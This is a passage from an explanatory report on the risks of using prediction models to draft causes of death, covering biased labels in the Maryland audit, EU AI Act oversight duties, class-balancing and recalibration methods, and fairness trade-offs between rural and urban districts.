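The reviewers may also have judged old cases with newer knowledge, since some key research on the danger of holding people face down appeared only after 2019. That cannot explain all the disputes, because the association's 2002 guide already said that deaths caused by police restraint could be classified as homicides. The guide also warned that there is often no single right answer about manner of death. The reviewers varied widely. One chose "undetermined" for 10 of 23 cases, and another never chose it.

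The audit still shows how an office's habits shape the labels in its files. Maryland classified 59 of the 87 deaths as undetermined, the same category it used for most of its drug deaths in 2008–2010. Its stated cause of death mentioned delirium or agitation in 42 of the 87 cases, often as "excited delirium", a diagnosis that major medical organisations now reject. A model trained on these files would learn to answer "undetermined" after a fatal restraint, and an examiner from the same office might see nothing wrong with the draft. The outside reviewers were more likely to notice because they did not share the office's habits.

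The reviewers could not supply evidence that nobody had collected. In 75 of the 87 cases, at least one reviewer found too little information about how long the restraint had lasted. The work was also slow, and preparation took more than a year before the reviews began. An office could apply the method to a sample of its files, but not to every death.

The state is now reviewing 41 of the deaths to decide whether to reopen criminal investigations. These are the 36 disputed homicides and five others in which two of the three reviewers chose homicide. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review* (2026) reports that the office found too little information to reopen the investigation of a 2013 death. The office had reached the same conclusion in August about a 2010 death. These decisions do not show that the reviewers were wrong,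 because a medical finding of homicide does not establish a crime.

### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the monitoring duties, these rules do not yet apply, and they may never cover software that drafts causes of death.

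The main objection to human review is that people often cannot tell when an output is wrong. Hefetz notes that AI systems are complex and opaque, which makes their conclusions harder to understand and contest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to software more often when its output is harder to check.

Oversight is much easier when the reviewer has something reliable to compare with the output. In *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, Stoykova, Porter and Beka (2024) consider software that transcribes police interviews low-risk if a human transcriber and the person interviewed both check the draft. In one study they cite, correcting the best program's transcript of a three-minute recording took 3.5 to 6.5 minutes, while typing it from scratch took about 11. The reviewer could replay the recording whenever a word looked doubtful.

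An examiner who reviews the farmer's draft has no such recording. The nearest equivalent is a blood sample, which someone has to take before the burial and pay to have tested.

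## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

A blood sample can settle the farmer's case, but it does not change the old files used to train the model. Developers and offices can try to compensate for flaws in those files in several ways, and the right one depends on the flaw.

| Fault in the files | Remedy that can address it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a category | More real cases, or no answer for that category | Cases from many offices |
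| Case mix unlike the district's | Base-rate correction, or weights that match local proportions | A trustworthy estimate of those proportions |
| Deaths missing from the record | Tests on a random sample of deaths that usually get none | Blood samples and laboratory work |
| Labels that are wrong or follow different rules | Relabelling to one standard | Expert time, and sometimes new tests |

### Balancing the training files

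Developers often respond to a rare category by making it look common. They can discard files from the common category (undersampling) or copy files from the rare one (oversampling). A popular variant of oversampling, called SMOTE, creates artificial cases instead of copies. It picks a rare case and one of its five nearest neighbours in the same category, then places a new case at a random point on the line between them. Reweighting keeps the files unchanged but makes errors on rare cases count for more in training. With 95 heart-disease files and five poisonings, each poisoning would count 19 times as much as each heart-disease file.

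All these methods change the base rate that the model learns. In the earlier example, findings that were five times as likely after poisoning as after other deaths meant a 9% chance of poisoning in the city and 36% in the village. A model trained on equal numbers of poisonings and other deaths would give 83% in both places, because it starts from even odds.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this effect in a simulation. They created 24 scenarios by varying the number of training patients (2,500 or 5,000), the number of patient characteristics the model used (3 to 24), and how common the outcome was (1%, 10% or 30%). They ran each scenario 2,000 times. In every run, they used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to train models on the original data and on undersampled, oversampled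 and SMOTE versions, then tested each model on 100,000 new simulated patients.

Balancing did not systematically improve the models' ability to rank patients by risk, and it inflated their predicted probabilities. When 1% of patients had the outcome, the typical balanced model overstated the odds at least 90-fold, which turns a true risk of 1% into about 48%. Undersampling also wasted data. When 1% of 2,500 patients had the outcome, it kept about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without.

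Later studies found the same problem with other kinds of model. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested six algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios. Models trained without balancing were always at least as well calibrated as those trained with it, and recalibration could not always fix the balanced models.

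*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on ten real clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. For undiagnosed diabetes, one model ranked patients equally well with and without undersampling (AUC 0.83), but undersampling raised its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, from 0.027 to 0.184. In one case undersampling improved the ranking, from 0.88 to 0.91, but again made the probabilities much worse. The study tested only balancing to equal numbers, so milder balancing might do less damage.

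Balancing has kept its good reputation partly because researchers judge it by the wrong measures. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) audited 71 studies of balancing methods and found none that reported calibration. They also compared SMOTE with no balancing in 636 combinations of dataset and algorithm. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the comparisons on a score that combines sensitivity and specificity, but in only 49.7% on AUC, and it worsened the Brier score in 74%.

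This evidence comes mainly from tabular data and yes-or-no outcomes, so it may not apply fully to a language model that chooses among many causes of death. One recent comparison that Intharah and colleagues cite found balancing more competitive with several categories.

Oversampling can also make a test unreliable if a developer copies or blends rare cases before setting test files aside, because near-duplicates of the test cases end up in the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE made this mistake. More than 20 studies that predicted premature birth had reported near-perfect scores, which fell sharply when other researchers set the test data aside before oversampling.

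Weights that match a real population are easier to defend than weights that make every category equal, but they have a cost too:

> effective number of files = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training files are rural, and the system will serve an area where half the deaths are rural. Each rural file then needs a weight of 5 and each urban file a weight of about 0.56. The weighted set carries roughly as much information as 360 equally weighted files, because half the total weight falls on the 100 rural files.

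### Moving the threshold instead

An office that wants to catch more rare cases can lower the probability at which the system raises a flag, instead of balancing the training data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared the two approaches on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, a fifth of them malignant. With the usual threshold of 50%, models trained on the original data found only about 30% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect as balancing but left the probabilities intact. Either way, the models found 69 to 75% of the cancers and correctly cleared 74 to 78% of the other women.

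The threshold can also reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. An office that orders toxicology whenever the predicted chance of poisoning exceeds 10% accepts up to nine negative tests for each poisoning it finds. This works only if about 10% of cases with a predicted chance of 10% are poisonings, so an office in a new district should correct the base rate first.

A developer who has already balanced the files can also use the base-rate formula, with 50% as the old base rate. This converts the 83% above to 9% for the city and 36% for the village. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, advises developers to recalibrate after balancing whenever decisions depend on the probabilities.

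### Recalibrating on local cases

Recalibration compares a model's probabilities with what happened in a set of local cases, then adjusts them. The common version works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

> new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept, *a*, raises or lowers all the probabilities. The slope, *b*, pulls them towards the middle if it is below 1 and spreads them out if it is above 1.

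Adjusting only the intercept takes fewer cases but may not be enough. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* reports results from two hospitals with limited resources. At one, the slope was already right, and adjusting the intercept left no significant misfit on a standard test. At the other, the model's probabilities were too extreme (a slope of 0.72), and significant misfit remained after the same adjustment.

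Estimates of how many local cases an office needs range from hundreds to more than ten thousand. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested both older methods and recent models pretrained on simulated tables. On real data, every model's probabilities became inaccurate when the outcome became more or less common, and recalibration on 500 local patients largely corrected them.

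Recalibrating on smaller samples made predictions less accurate. In a simulation where the true risks were known, using 100 patients raised one model's average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Even using 500 patients raised the error slightly when the model had been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population and needed little correction.

Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a hospital network in Tennessee that uses a model to predict readmission. According to a sample-size guideline, one of its two mostly rural hospitals needed 16,461 cases to recalibrate the model and had 3,187, while the other needed 15,299 and had 905. The main city hospital needed 14,224 and had 42,303.

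The figures of 500 and 16,000 differ largely because the studies set different standards. Ebrahim tested whether recalibration improved the probabilities, while the guideline requires enough cases to estimate the correction precisely. In Tennessee, recalibration on the few available cases brought the rural hospitals closer to the ideal on average, but the results varied more from year to year.

Combining the three hospitals' data helped little, because the city hospital supplied 88 to 97% of the cases and so determined the correction. Copying rural cases to reach the guideline's number seemed to help one rural hospital but not the smaller one. This apparent success may be partly chance, because copies contain no new information and the comparison covered only three pairs of years.

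The example office, with 200 rural deaths a year, would need two and a half years to collect 500, and only about 50 of those would be poisonings. Five similar offices could collect 500 together in six months. But they would have to decide whether their districts are alike enough to share a correction, and *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that nobody has agreed on how narrowly to define "local". Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris.

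Recalibration also requires knowing reliably whether each of those 500 deaths was an overdose. If the local record misses most overdoses, as in the invented district described earlier, recalibration would lower the model's probabilities too far, and the office would believe it had corrected them.

### Adding data from other hospitals

In the intensive-care experiments described earlier, Tan and colleagues also tried adding data from another hospital for only one ethnic group. They then checked whether any property of the added data predicted better accuracy for that group.

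Extra data helped a group when it brought the model's predicted rate of the outcome closer to the group's true rate. The group's share of the data, the number of its patients and their similarity to those at the target hospital did not predict whether the data would help. Developers can use this rule only if they have reliable outcome data for the local group, which poorly recorded districts lack.

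The study also tested recalibration after adding data, using 200 patients set aside for the purpose. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, middle and worst choice of added hospital.

| Added hospital | Recalibrated? | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
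| Middle | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Middle | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues write that combining extra data with recalibration improved the worst results on average, but their figures show this improvement only for white patients. For patients listed as "Other", the worst result became much worse. The correction was probably fitted mostly to everyone else, because this group made up only 2 to 20% of patients at each hospital, or roughly 4 to 40 in a sample of 200. The study also used a flexible recalibration method that did worst in Ebrahim's tests on small samples.

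The paper concludes that choosing the right data matters more than recalibrating. But it compares the best choice of hospital without recalibration against the worst choice with it, which favours data selection. A developer also would not know which hospital was best until after testing. Even adding patients from the same hospital sometimes made the model less accurate for Black and "Other" patients.

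### Why corrections failed on Bristol's crime data

Bo and colleagues tried four methods to even out their models' errors between Bristol wards with different populations: oversampling, reweighting, MixUp (which blends existing records into new ones), and adding random noise to copied records. They counted a method as effective if it reduced the gap in error between two kinds of ward by more than 25%.

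In the forecasts for 2022, only 3 of 64 combinations of method, model and population feature passed, compared with 6 of 64 when all the years were split at random. Some attempts made disparities worse. For one model, adding noise widened the difference in average error between wards with many and few Chinese residents from 13.2 to 24.4 crimes per 1,000 people.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the methods failed because they depend on future data resembling the training data. More than half of the features shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. Recorded crime fell during the pandemic lockdowns. The models also used the number of pupils eligible for free school meals, which rose after the rules changed in 2018, and population figures from a census held once a decade. The methods did better with a random split, which fits this explanation, but three successes against six is weak evidence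 for it, and a few successes in so many attempts could be luck.

Removing race and religion from the data barely changed the largest gap, because other features, such as information on schools and jobs, still reflected who lived where. Deleting the district's name from a death file could fail for the same reason.

### Better records

The remaining option is to improve the files themselves. By the square-root rule given earlier, going from 100 rural files to 400 halves the part of the error that depends on them. At American prices, the 300 extra autopsies would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. Toxicology with a careful scene report should cost far less and would be enough for many poisonings. As in the monitoring plan, the office should randomly choose which deaths to investigate.

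Toxicology tests on stored blood can correct past records if the office kept samples from deaths it did not test. In the invented rural district, 700 of every 1,000 deaths had no test. Testing a random 200 of them would typically reveal 20 overdoses, which implies about 70 in all 700, with a 95% range of 46 to 105. Adding the 30 already on record puts the true base rate near 10% instead of 3%. The office could then correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. Some poisons break down in storage, so old samples may still underestimate the rate.

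Common coding rules are probably the cheapest improvement for new files. A toxicology field with separate entries for "negative" and "not tested" costs almost nothing and prevents the confusion found in the Romanian registry. Offices also need a shared rule for when to call a death undetermined. Old files take longer to fix. Recoding FEAT's 7,748 files at ten minutes each would take about 1,300 hours. Checking only suspect labels, as researchers did in Ohio, would be faster but would miss errors that every office makes.

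Institutions that cannot legally share files can still train a model together through federated learning. Each institution trains a copy on its own files and sends only the model's updated internal numbers to a coordinator, who averages them and sends the result back for another round. This widens the range of cases without moving any files. But the average usually weights each institution by its number of files. A county office with 100 files that joined FEAT's six institutions would have a weight of 1.3%, and the city hospital in Tennessee dominated its network in the same way. Federated training also does not change each office's labels, so the institutions would still need common labeling rules.

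### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Even with perfect records, a model usually cannot treat two districts equally in every sense. Suppose poisoning causes 20% of a certain kind of death in a city and 40% in a village district. A model gives each death either a 60% or a 10% chance of poisoning, and both figures are accurate in both places. The office flags every death that the model gives a 60% chance.

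| Per 1,000 deaths | City | Village district |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonings | 200 | 400 |
| Deaths given a 60% chance | 200, including 120 poisonings | 600, including 360 poisonings |
| Deaths given a 10% chance | 800, including 80 poisonings | 400, including 40 poisonings |
| Share of poisonings flagged | 60% | 90% |
| Share of other deaths wrongly flagged | 10% | 40% |

The model is equally well calibrated in both places, but it misses 40% of the city's poisonings and only 10% of the village's. Its false alarm rate among non-poisonings is also four times as high in the village as in the city.

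Suppose a developer equalises the error rates, so that the model flags 80% of poisonings and 10% of other deaths everywhere. A flag would then be right 67% of the time in the city and 84% in the village, so no single probability would be correct for both. Tan and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on this conflict, which disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

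An office therefore has to choose, and as with the measures in an audit, the choice depends on whether the model's output is a probability that an examiner reads or a flag that triggers a blood test. If it is a flag, the office may accept more false alarms in one place to miss fewer poisonings there. Better evidence eases the conflict because it brings predictions closer to perfect.

### Limiting where a system is used

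When no correction is good enough, an office can restrict how it uses the system. It might withhold the system's proposed cause of death when there is no toxicology, or use the system only in districts where it has been validated. Forensic work on teeth shows why local validation matters. Riaz, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Forensic Anthropology*, report that models for estimating a person's sex often exceed 90% accuracy in internal tests but do worse on other populations. They call for models and baselines specific to each population.

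The main objection is that restrictions most affect the districts with the least help. A rule against proposing causes without toxicology could leave most of their deaths without a draft. The nearest forensic pathologist may be hours away, and a coroner without medical training might do better with an imperfect system than with none. Requiring local validation can also make the restrictions permanent, because a district with few files cannot easily validate the system.

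However, a system that misses more poisonings in villages harms the people who live there, and they are unlikely to find out. It also distorts the statistics that guide spending on tests and prevention.

Whether the system helps a village depends on how well local examiners do without it. Suppose a village coroner working alone recognises 5 of 30 poisonings and would recognise 15 with the system, while a city examiner using it recognises 27. The village still gets worse results than the city, but withholding the system would mean missing ten more poisonings there. If local examiners already recognise 20 and the system's drafts reduce that to 10, as in an earlier example, the office should not use them. A local trial is needed to find out which case applies.

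Until then, a partial restriction seems better than either extreme. The software could list missing tests and search the medical literature in every district, but propose a cause of death only in districts where it has passed a local test. It could also produce hidden drafts for a random sample of rural deaths that also get toxicology, so that the district gradually collects the cases needed for validation. A supplier that wants to sell there could reasonably pay for the toxicology.
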